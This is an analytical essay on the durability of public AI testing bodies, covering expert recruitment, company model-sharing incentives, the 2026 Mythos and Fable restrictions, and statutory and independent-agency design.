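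People can overestimate or underestimate how long an institution will last. Williamson thought that mining-town workers often accepted vague assurances and assessed the risks only after something had gone wrong. Such optimism can help an oversight body get past its tipping point, but the people who were misled may be harder to recruit next time.

The model also makes joining a now-or-never choice. Pindyck and Solimano review models in which sunk costs and uncertainty make it valuable to wait. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0.98 or 0.75, whatever participants do, and an election next year will show which. Joining now is worth about 9b on average, or 1b after costs. Waiting a year and joining only if s turns out to be 0.98 is worth about 3b after costs, so a sensible participant waits. If survival also depends on participation, a year in which everyone waits could cause the body to fail.

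Differences in participants' entry costs can help a body get started. Rodrik allows investors to have different entry costs, so some invest when others won't. Suppose a fifth of the participants have a cost of 3b. They join even if nobody else does, which raises s to about 0.80 and the value of joining to 4.1b. Anyone with a cost of 4b then joins too, and the process can continue. But if the rest all have costs of 8b, none of them join, and participation stays at one-fifth.

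Early benefits make longevity less important. A company may learn about a dangerous flaw within weeks and keep that knowledge even if the body closes a month later. If such benefits are worth 3b, the remaining cost is 5b, and the break-even s falls to about 0.84, an expected life of about six years. With the original floor of 0.75, the tipping point falls to 40 percent. Raising the floor to 0.85 as well makes joining worthwhile even if nobody else joins, which neither change could do alone. Universal refusal is then no longer self-confirming.

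The model assumes that a reversal only ends the benefits, but some reversals do further harm. When a body closes, an expert can look for another job and a company can stop sharing its models. When a government redirects the body instead, officials who didn't make the original promises may take over the company's secrets, and an expert may have their name attached to work they object to. If a reversal costs the participant a further 5b, the break-even s rises from 0.92 to about 0.95, which corresponds to an expected life of about 20 years. The tipping point with the original floor rises from 74 to 88 percent.

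A milder redirection may not drive anyone away. In Rodrik's model, investors stay after a small reversal because leaving would cost them more than accepting the lower return. Companies and staff might remain at a partly redirected body for the same reason. Few departures are therefore weak evidence that the body still does what they joined it for.

Protection against closure can even make joining less attractive. Suppose a body starts at the original break-even point, where its only risk is closure. A new law forbids closure and s rises to 0.95, but hostile governments redirect the body instead, and the participant then loses 5b. The value of joining falls from 8b to about 7.8b, so a participant who was just willing to join now stays out, even though the body lasts longer.

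## Experts deciding whether to join

A machine-learning researcher who joins a public testing body usually takes a pay cut, forfeits some company shares, loses access to large computing clusters and risks falling behind in a fast-moving field. Only some of these losses depend on how long the body lasts.

A researcher who joins takes a pay cut every year until they leave. Two years of lower pay cost the same whether the body then closes or continues for decades, so in the survival model the pay cut lowers the yearly benefit, b, and does not change the entry cost, c. The top salary on the General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale, is just under $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies can pay senior researchers several times that, including shares.

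Shares are different because companies usually hand them over in stages, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. The researcher takes that loss at the start and may need years of worthwhile work to make up for it. Someone who loses the new job within days, as Collin Burns did at the US center, has no time to do so.

How much the loss of computing power matters to an expert depends on the work they want to do. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites an estimate that a government cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, and puts xAI's Colossus cluster at 200,000. The government cluster would be nearly useless to a researcher who wants to train large models, but it might work well for a tester.

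Skills become outdated faster the longer someone is away from industry, so a durable employer doesn't solve that problem and may make it worse. Testers do at least see models before almost anyone else. They have less to show their next employer if they can't publish, which has been a problem at the US center since its public reports stopped in June.

### Job security and influence

In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) ask why officials would make relationship-specific investments, such as mastering an agency's records and procedures, when they might lose the job or see others misuse their work.

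Their model has two periods. In each, a legislature decides how much freedom to give an official, who then chooses a policy within those limits. The policy's results also depend on a random event, which the official can foresee and adjust for only by becoming an expert, at a cost c. "Zealots" care about the policy's results, while "slackers" care only about pay, and the legislature can't tell them apart. After the first period, the official decides whether to stay. One who wants to stay can do so with probability ρ, which measures job security.

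Gailmard and Patty make four assumptions:

1. In the second period, an outside job pays more than the government one.
2. Expertise costs a zealot more than it is worth for one period's work, but less than it could be worth over two.
3. An untrained slacker chooses the same policy as an untrained zealot would.
4. A zealot hired in the second period will become an expert if first-period zealots find it worthwhile.

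Slackers leave after the first period for better pay elsewhere, so they don't become experts. Untrained zealots leave too. An expert zealot may stay, but only if influence over policy is worth more to them than the lost pay. The legislature is willing to give experts some freedom because they can respond to events it can't foresee. It gives none to officials it knows are untrained, because they would only push policy toward their own preferences.

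If we regroup the terms in Gailmard and Patty's condition, a zealot becomes an expert when

g + ρ[G − (w − r)] ≥ c

Here g is the policy gain from being an expert in the first period, and G is the policy gain from staying for the second period rather than leaving the job to a newcomer. The outside wage is w and the government wage is r, so an expert who stays gives up w − r in pay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that g is 3, G is 6, the pay gap is 2 and expertise costs 5. The zealot then needs at least an even chance of keeping the job. If the pay gap grows to 3, the required chance rises to two-thirds. If the gap is 2 but experts get no more freedom than newcomers, and one newcomer in three is a zealot, G falls to 2. That is just enough to make up for the lost pay, so no one will become an expert even with perfect job security.

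Job security and influence therefore work only together. Their drawback is that everyone who becomes an expert and stays has strong views about policy. Gailmard and Patty call this "politicized competence" and find no equilibrium in which neutral officials become experts. If the legislature's aims differ too much from the officials', it prefers to give them no freedom and do without their expertise.

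An AI testing body seldom makes policy, but its staff have influence if they choose what to test and other officials act on the results. A government can remove that influence without dismissing anyone. The people most willing to accept lower pay for this work may also be unusually worried about AI, and an administration that finds those worries exaggerated would then have a reason to control their work closely.

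The model assumes that expertise is useful mainly inside government, which fits AI testing less well. Gailmard and Patty show that their results still hold if some of the expertise is valuable elsewhere, provided that it doesn't raise outside pay so much that slackers acquire it too. In AI it might, because a year spent testing several companies' unreleased models could make someone very attractive to a private employer. People with no interest in policy might then join for the experience and leave once they had it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found in a related model that agencies whose expertise has private value need quite different rules on pay and promotion from those whose expertise has little.

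### What happens when the government changes

The best causal evidence on political turnover comes from Brazilian schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco 2022) compares municipalities where the mayor's party barely lost or barely won an election. Chance largely decides such close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. When a new party took over, it replaced staff across several public services, and test scores in municipal schools fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations.

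A 2018 version of the study covers the 2008 and 2012 elections in more detail. One year after a change of party, the replacement rate was 28 percentage points higher for headmasters and 11 points higher for teachers. Politicians appointed about 60 percent of municipal headmasters. About two-thirds of teachers had job security, but officials could still transfer them. In the same places, schools outside the mayor's control showed no effect on staffing or scores, which makes a local economic shock an unlikely explanation. Total municipal spending didn't fall either. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

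The Brazilian results support the claim that turnover harms a public service when politicians control its jobs. They don't show that the expectation of turnover keeps good candidates from joining, which is the effect that matters most here. The harm would probably also be a different size at an AI testing body. Students' scores fell by roughly a third as much as successful education programs raise them, even though schools can replace teachers from a large pool. A small testing body might lose its only specialist in some kind of attack.

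American civil servants mostly stay when a new president takes office. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, analyzed the careers of more than three million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 and found substantial stability, with exceptions near the top. In an earlier version of the paper, the yearly departure rate among career senior executives rose from about 7.7 percent to 9.3 percent in a new president's first year, or about 110 extra departures from a corps of 7,000. Mid-grade professionals became slightly less likely to leave, perhaps because their bosses' departures opened promotions.

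The effect was larger in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's views. Over three years, an estimated 19.75 percent of senior executives would leave a high-priority agency with no such clash and no change of president, compared with 25.85 percent at a low-priority agency with both a clash and a new president. Employees also left less often when the president's annual address to Congress mentioned their agency's field, which fits Gailmard and Patty's idea that people stay for influence.

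Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found political cycles among political appointees but not in the civil service between 1997 and 2019. Senior executives are a tiny fraction of the workforce, and Bolton and colleagues found little movement below them, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

These studies suggest that, at an AI body, a director or team leader is more likely to leave because of an election than the people running tests are. I put only moderate weight on this because most federal employees don't have a company offering them several times their salary, and Bolton and colleagues' data omit classified roles and sensitive occupations, which may include some of the closest equivalents to AI security testers.

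### Departures in 2025 and 2026

The two studies' data end before 2025, when far more technical staff left. That year, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs, 14 percent of those employed at the end of 2024, according to an analysis by the journal Science quoted in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs since Trump took*. At the 14 research agencies that Science examined closely, departures outnumbered hires 11 to 1, for a net loss of 4,224, according to Slashdot's summary of the analysis, *US Government Lost More Than 10,000 STEM PhDs Last Year*.

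Few of these departures were formal layoffs. The government classes most as voluntary, but *The Unraveling of Public Science*, by the Partnership for Public Service, notes that many employees feared dismissal. More than 700 people left NIST, the US center's parent agency, in 2025. According to the American Institute of Physics, only about 80 of them used the deferred resignation program, which kept employees on the payroll for some months if they agreed to leave.

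Haddad (2026) found in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* that departures across the government had returned to about their usual rate by August 2026, while hiring remained about a quarter below normal. Departure rates varied widely, and government attorneys were quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. Outsiders may find such patterns harder to track in future. On 1 December, Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* that the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had disabled public access to two workforce dashboards while it reviewed the underlying data.

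These numbers show that technical staff will leave government in large numbers under enough pressure. They are poor evidence about willingness to join, because hiring may have been low because agencies offered few jobs, not because candidates refused them. The figures also don't separate AI testers from other scientists, and most of the US center's staff were still there in March 2025, according to Reich.

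### Whether pay and mission matter more

Perhaps experts care little about durability and mainly want decent pay, a quick job offer and work that matters. The UK institute's record partly supports this. Although no statute protects it, it has grown far larger than the US center and, by Transformer's figures, has nearly twice as much money per employee. Its interim director since September 2025 is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so it has attracted senior people without offering them much formal permanence.

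In this comparison, however, the effect of money is hard to separate from the effect of durability. A large budget pays for salaries and computing, but it also suggests that the government intends to keep the institute. The UK institute also survived a change of governing party in 2024, which probably reassured later recruits. Its record shows that a body can recruit well without a statute, but it does not show that recruits would ignore a serious threat of closure.

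The US center provides further evidence that mission matters to experts. Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026, more than two years after he joined and after a change of president. But one person's decision to stay is weak evidence of how many others declined to apply.

The survival model suggests that pay and durability can partly replace each other. If an expert values the work at 3 a year and gives up 2 in pay, the yearly net benefit b is 1. If joining also costs 8 at the start, the expert needs the body to have a yearly survival probability of about 0.92. A raise of 1 doubles b and lowers the required probability to 0.79, which gives the body an expected life of just under five years. If the pay gap is 3 or more, b is zero or negative, and even a permanent body won't attract this expert.

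The body's durability is likely to matter least to people who give up little to join, such as recent graduates, and most to senior researchers with unvested shares or plans for long projects. Pay and mission probably decide whether most experts consider the job, so a government that strengthens only the body's legal status may attract fewer of them than it hopes.

### Special pay, secondments and return rights

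Two American proposals would make technical hiring easier. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the center hire critical technical experts and pay them more than the General Schedule allows, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A Senate bill that Todd Young introduced in February 2026 would extend through 2035 NIST's authority to hire such experts, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki.

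Even with permission to pay more, the center would need a budget large enough to cover the higher salaries. If it spent half of a $10 million budget on staff, it could afford 20 people who each cost $250,000 a year, or 10 who each cost $500,000. The FAS memo recommends 80 to 150 technical staff, with retention bonuses and the separate federal pay scales for senior specialists. It estimates that the enlarged center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

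OPM has told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans, with a goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). Early-career recruits usually give up less by joining government, but they can't easily replace people who have spent years studying frontier models.

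An expert loses less by joining on secondment, in which an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed term, or with a guaranteed right to return to the old job. If return rights cut the entry cost in the last example from 8 to 4, the required survival probability falls to 0.79, as it did with the raise. The old employer makes the promise, so it holds even if the government closes the body.

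Return rights are less useful for keeping people. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a better outside option makes an official less likely to stay and so less likely to learn things that are useful only in government. Return rights also create a conflict of interest if the old employer is an AI company. A tester who expects to return there may go easy on its models, and its competitors may refuse to show the tester theirs. A university raises fewer such worries, so Reich's loan from Stanford is a better example to follow.

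The Great American AI Act would also restrict what temporary outsiders can do. Before a fellow, contractor or consultant did AI-related work for an agency, that person and the agency's head would both have to certify that the work included no inherently governmental functions, meaning decisions reserved for officials. A visiting researcher could probably run tests under this rule but not decide how the government should respond to the results. Secondees would then have little influence as well as short tenures.

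### Weaker protection for career staff

Permanent employees have also become less secure. In January 2025, Trump revived Schedule F, a plan from his first term that would convert many mid- and high-level career officials to at-will employees, whom the government can dismiss much more easily. Supporters expect the change to make officials more responsive and poor performers easier to remove. The Democracy Reform Primer Series' *Implementing Schedule F* reviews research that links merit-based civil services to better performance and less corruption, and finds no clear evidence that officials systematically use their discretion against presidents.

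An order in April 2025 made new recruits' jobs less secure by requiring agencies to approve them before they could move from probation to permanent employment. This may matter more than Schedule F for a young testing body, because many of its staff are recent hires and most don't make policy.

Legal protection also helps only if managers respect it. *‘Dumbsizing’* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026) quotes the resignation letter of Sheri Mecklenburg, a federal prosecutor who wrote that the Justice Department had put her on leave without written notice of the reason and had threatened to dismiss her despite her civil service protection. Her letter gives only one side of the dispute, but an expert considering a government job would have reason to ask how managers have treated people with the same protection, as well as what the law provides.

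## AI companies deciding how much access to give

A company that stops cooperating with a public testing body can withhold its next model, but it can't take back what the testers learned from the last one. So before sharing anything, it has to judge how long the body will keep doing the same work and what other officials might one day do with the findings.

### Levels of access

Access to a model ranges from sending it ordinary queries to having its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

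| Level of access | What testers can learn | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to a released model | What any customer could find out | Little that it doesn't risk already |
| Early access to an unreleased model | Its abilities and flaws before launch | Leaks about the product and a later launch |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What it could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards | A written record of dangerous abilities |
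| Internal records, such as incident reports and customer lists | Who uses the model and how the company handles problems | Lost trade secrets, and evidence of what it knew and when |
| Model weights | How the model behaves when testers alter it themselves | Theft of the whole product |

Leaked weights would do the most damage. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that researchers have shown that an attacker who has the weights can always find a way around the safeguards trained into a model. Companies can often avoid that risk by letting testers use a version that runs on the company's own computers.

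Testing a model before release risks delaying it. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system that gives the government access to advanced models up to 30 days early, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). A month is a long time for a company whose rivals are about to release something similar. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's own plan for federal testing clause by clause. The plan would let a developer release a model if the testers missed a deadline.

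It is harder to guard against how findings are used later. In the earlier example of a model that could break into hospital networks, a regulator could cite the testers' report to demand stronger safeguards, and an export official could cite it to keep the model from foreign customers. If someone later used the model for such an attack, the victims could cite the report in court to show that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI's plan would leave developers liable for severe harms with no blanket exemption, so such a lawsuit is plausible. A favorable report could also help a company defend itself, but the company has to agree to the test before it knows whether the report will be favorable.

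### What the testing agreements promise

The US center's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. By May 2026, when the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had renegotiated the earlier two to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A spokesperson said the older partnerships were ongoing and reflected updated memoranda of understanding.

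A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do and gives neither a right to sue. A company can end the cooperation in practice by not submitting its next model. The government can end it by giving the testers other work, or continue it on different terms, as it did with the 2024 agreements. The same is true of the UK institute, which also depends on companies' consent.

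Giving access is less risky for a developer that can easily stop. Neither company had to promise ten years of access in 2024, and a developer that dislikes how the testers behave can leave before it has shared much. But the center's staff can't make promises on behalf of officials at the Treasury, the NSA or the export-control office, who may reach their own conclusions about a model.

### The ratchet effect

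In a planned economy, a factory manager who beats this year's target can expect a higher one next year, so a sensible manager produces less than the factory could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole modeled it in 1985. More generally, people reveal less information when they expect it to bring them tougher terms later. The problem is similar to hold-up, but the stronger side exploits what it has learned rather than what its partner has invested.

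An AI company that shows testers everything may reveal to officials how capable its models are, how long it can tolerate a delay, or how much stronger it could make its safeguards. Suppose it will submit one model this year and another next year, and then the arrangement ends. In either year, full access gives the company a net benefit of 3, because the testers find flaws it missed, and partial access gives it 1. (These numbers are invented too.) If the company gives full access this year, officials may, with probability q, use what they learn to impose tougher terms next year, which would reduce its benefit by 4. If it gives partial access, they learn too little to do so.

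The company has no later terms to protect next year, so it will give full access then whatever happens. Its total for the two years is

- full access this year: 3 + 3 − 4q = 6 − 4q
- partial access this year: 1 + 3 = 4

Full access is better for a company only if q, the chance of tougher terms, is below one-half. A company that puts that chance at 60 percent will hold back, even though full access is worth three times as much in the year it is given.

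Being able to leave helps somewhat. If the company could escape the tougher terms by refusing next year's test, it would lose that year's benefit of 3 instead of taking a loss of 4, and would share fully as long as q was below two-thirds. But this works only if the tougher terms are part of the testing agreement. An export control, for example, applies whether or not the company still cooperates with the testers.

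The government could lower q by promising to keep findings away from officials who might act on them. That would defeat some of the purpose of testing, since people want the government to act if a model turns out to be dangerous. The government could instead promise that officials will act only on certain kinds of findings and by a known procedure. This narrower promise would preserve more of the public benefit of testing and might reassure companies nearly as much.

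### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company therefore gave the first version to only 12 launch partners in April 2026, so they could repair their own systems, and then to about 40 more US software companies. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a similar small group and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards.

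In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers helped Anthropic's staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. The US center also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer.

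On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

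People still disagree about whether the danger justified the government's response. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's research, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the research. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks also denied that the response was connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

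The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. It also says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of their view, and it is slightly at odds with the report that the center and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes, though testers can think safeguards are strong overall and still want one weakness fixed.

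The episode is weak evidence that sharing a model with the center is dangerous. The warning came from a private company testing a product already on sale, so Anthropic could have refused the center all access and still received the same letter. It is better evidence that sharing offers little protection. After months of testing and advance notice, Anthropic got 90 minutes to answer a complaint. Companies that hoped full access would get them at least a few days now have reason to value it less.

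Anthropic's customer list looks more like a case of the ratchet effect. Several weeks before the launch, the company gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Post reported that this damaged trust and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also tied the controls to worries about China.

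So information that Anthropic volunteered may have helped bring on the restrictions. But officials may have objected to the extra customers themselves, and intelligence agencies might have learned of them without the disclosure. A company that hid its customer list would take a different risk, since officials would probably react worse if they discovered the names on their own.

Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, computing power for their research, and its misuse reports before publication. This seems at first to contradict the ratchet effect, but Anthropic was under pressure because the government had just disabled its best products in an afternoon. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was also preparing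 to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry if the government could switch off its models at will. OpenAI was under some pressure too. In late June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The amount of access a company offers is a poor measure of how far it trusts the government, because a company that fears the government may share more models while being less candid about them. For instance, it may not tell testers where its own staff would look for problems. Outsiders would find this almost impossible to detect.

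The legal basis for the controls was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems, and called its legal ground "very shaky". Kahn described the result as a licensing system that officials ran while denying that it existed. To estimate q, a company would have had to guess which laws the government might use and which officials would use them.

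### Whether companies prefer a weak evaluator

Companies may share more with a testing body because it is fragile. If the body can't fine anyone or block a release, and may be gone in a few years, a company that works with it takes little risk that it will grow into a regulator. The company also gets free expert testing and some credit for acting responsibly. The record is at least consistent with this explanation, since the leading American developers have all submitted models to bodies with no power over them.

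The two-period example supports the argument if we assume that the threat of tougher terms disappears when the body closes. If the body closes, the company loses next year's benefit whichever level of access it chose this year. Let s be the chance that the body survives into next year. Full access raises the company's benefit by 2 this year and lowers its expected benefit next year by 4qs, so the company shares fully if 4qs is less than 2. When q is 0.6, it holds back if the body is certain to survive but shares fully if s is 0.75.

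However, other officials can keep the body's findings after it closes. If they are just as likely to act on them, the expected cost is 4q whether or not the body closes. With q at 0.6, that is 2.4, which is more than 2, so the company holds back at every value of s. This version seems more realistic given the events of June 2026, when the center had little part in the decision to impose the controls and its weakness did not restrain the officials who made it.

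OpenAI's lobbying also counts against the idea that companies want a fragile evaluator. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its June plan would make the center the government's main evaluator of advanced models and require developers to submit to the center's tests before release.

But OpenAI wasn't asking for a strong regulator. Under its plan, the center couldn't block a release, and federal rules would replace state AI safety laws. Khan notes that, because of the deadline, the testing requirement would bind only to the extent that the center had enough staff to keep up. Khan also warns that required audits and tests could add costs for startups trying to catch up with the largest developers, which gives those developers a self-interested reason to support the requirements. Anthropic's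 proposal, by contrast, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. A company gives up little by making proposals like these, so they are only moderate evidence of what it would accept.

The two views are fairly compatible if companies care about an evaluator's powers and its durability separately. Limiting an evaluator's powers makes sharing safer, but limiting its lifespan does little to help and means the company must explain its systems again to the next evaluator. One lasting evaluator with published rules would also spare developers from dealing with several agencies with different requirements.

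The administration moved toward a single set of rules in the summer but kept them private. On 4 August it reviewed a voluntary testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

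Because the framework is secret, like the private testing agreements, the government stakes little of its reputation on keeping to it. A startup that wasn't part of the discussions also can't tell what it would be agreeing to.

### Compelled access

A legislature could take the decision away from companies. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group praised the UK institute's technical ability but objected that there was no clear way for its findings to lead to regulatory action.

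Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and can request access to the model through a programming interface or access to its source code. It can also restrict the model's sale and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In September, three U.S. senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models, according to Reuters reporting summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to aim to prevent catastrophes when designing their products, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled who would run the tests. One of them, Amy Klobuchar, said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and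 test their models. The draft Great American AI Act is milder, and would require developers to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

A legal requirement can stop AI companies from openly refusing access, but it does less to make reluctant companies cooperate. Good testing depends on help that is hard to write into a statute, such as engineers explaining how a model works or mentioning the weakness that worries them most. A company that fears what officials will do with the results can provide only what the law requires. It has more reason to do so if a bad result can block a release than if testers can only report it, as in OpenAI's plan.

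Compulsory testing also takes away a company's option to refuse later tests. In the two-period example, a company that could refuse next year's test was willing to share fully as long as the chance of tougher terms was at most two-thirds, but the limit fell to one-half if it couldn't refuse. A company that expects compulsory testing in a few years might therefore share less now, while it still has a choice.

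But the same law could also restrain the government. It could specify which findings justify a restriction, how much notice a developer gets and who hears an appeal, none of which was clear to Anthropic in June. Companies would then have less reason to fear being candid, though they would still have to judge whether a later legislature will keep those limits and whether officials will obey them. A government could also leave the law unchanged but underfund the testers, and a required test soon becomes a formality if nobody is available to run it by the deadline.

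Making access compulsory mostly moves the commitment problem from the testing agreement to the law. That is probably an improvement, because repealing a statute takes longer than ending an agreement by letter, and more people notice. The legal requirement matters most for the company least willing to cooperate, which can decline to take part in a voluntary system.

### The September 2026 accord

The White House instead chose a voluntary safety accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to internal controls and monitoring, independent audits, and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald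 Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord was "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Here the companies make the promise and the public has to decide whether to believe it. By early November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, so a developer that hired a lenient auditor, or ignored a strict one, might face no consequences.

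The companies have some reasons to comply. A scandal could bring the legislation that the accord leaves room for, and they learned in June how fast the government can act against a developer it distrusts. But the threat of such action isn't tied to the accord's terms. A company might protect itself better by staying on good terms with the White House than by passing an audit, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a good technical record isn't enough.

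Two months is too short to judge whether the companies will keep their word, and most of what they promised is easy to do when it doesn't interfere with a launch. The test will come when an auditor objects to a model that its developer badly wants to release. If the developer delays the release and says why, the accord will have had an effect. If no such case ever becomes public, outsiders won't know whether the auditors had no objections or the companies overruled them.

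All of these duties apply to the companies, so a developer deciding whether to hand over a model without its safeguards learns nothing from them about what officials will do with the results.

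## Statutes and independent agencies

A law could require a company to submit its model and also limit what officials do with it. How far anyone should rely on such a law depends on how hard it would be to undo. One rough measure is the number of veto players who would have to agree to the change.

### From a minister's decision to a constitution

| Legal foundation | Who must agree to undo it | Example |
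|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision | The minister or a successor | The US center and the UK institute |
| Executive order | The president or a successor | The classified cyber testing that Trump ordered in June 2026 |
| British statute | A majority in the House of Commons, which the government usually has | The Bank of England's control of interest rates |
| US statute | The House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers without the president | The Federal Trade Commission |
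| EU regulation | The European Commission, which must propose the change, then the European Parliament and a large majority of member states | The AI Act |
| US Constitution | Two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states | The president's control of executive officials, as the Supreme Court now reads it |

The US center has the least durable kind of legal basis. It exists because a commerce secretary decided to create it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to write the center into statute to make its work permanent, MeriTalk reported.

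The UK institute is at the same level, since it is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. A statute would help it less than it would help the US center, because a British government usually controls the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can do little more than delay a repeal. But a law that is easy to repeal can still last. The Bank of England's power to set interest rates has rested on an ordinary act of Parliament since 1998, and governments of both main parties have kept it.

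The EU AI Office combines the weakest kind of legal basis with powers that are among the hardest to remove. The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024 and could presumably reorganize it the same way. But the AI Act gives the Commission the powers the office uses, and the Commission can't give them up unless the Parliament and the member states agree.

Even so, in November 2025, only about fifteen months after the Act came into force, the Commission proposed amending it, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendments would also give the AI Office more systems to supervise, so companies had more reason to doubt the Act's timetable than the office's survival.

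The number of veto players can overstate how hard a statute is to repeal if they all want the same thing. A House, Senate and president from one party may act almost like a single decision-maker, although most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The count also covers only formal repeal. A secretary may be able to reassign a statutory body's staff without anyone else's agreement.

### The argument for independence

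An independent agency has a second kind of protection, because politicians have less control over the people who run it. The argument for giving AI testers this protection has three premises:

1. People invest less in a body that a later government can easily reverse.
2. Insulating the body from politicians makes reversal less likely.
3. The insulation is itself hard to reverse.

The survival model supports the first premise, at least for participants who give up a lot to join, though better pay can partly make up for an institution's short expected life. The second premise is harder to test because governments don't choose agency designs at random. This complicates the obvious method of comparing how long agencies of different designs last, which the political scientists David Lewis and Daniel Carpenter have used for American agencies.

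Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians insulate agencies when they expect to lose power. Suppose a party expects to govern for a share p of future years. Insulation costs it k in lost control in each year it governs, and saves it g in each year its opponents do. It gains from insulating the agency if

(1 − p)g > pk

A party that expects to govern half the time will insulate if g is larger than k. One that expects to govern 80 percent of the time will do so only if g is more than four times k.

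If Moe is right, the founders of insulated agencies tended to care a great deal about them and fear what their opponents would do. Strong supporters would make such an agency last longer whatever its legal form, while determined opponents would shorten its life. A simple comparison of lifespans mixes both effects with the effect of insulation, so it could overstate or understate how much insulation helps.

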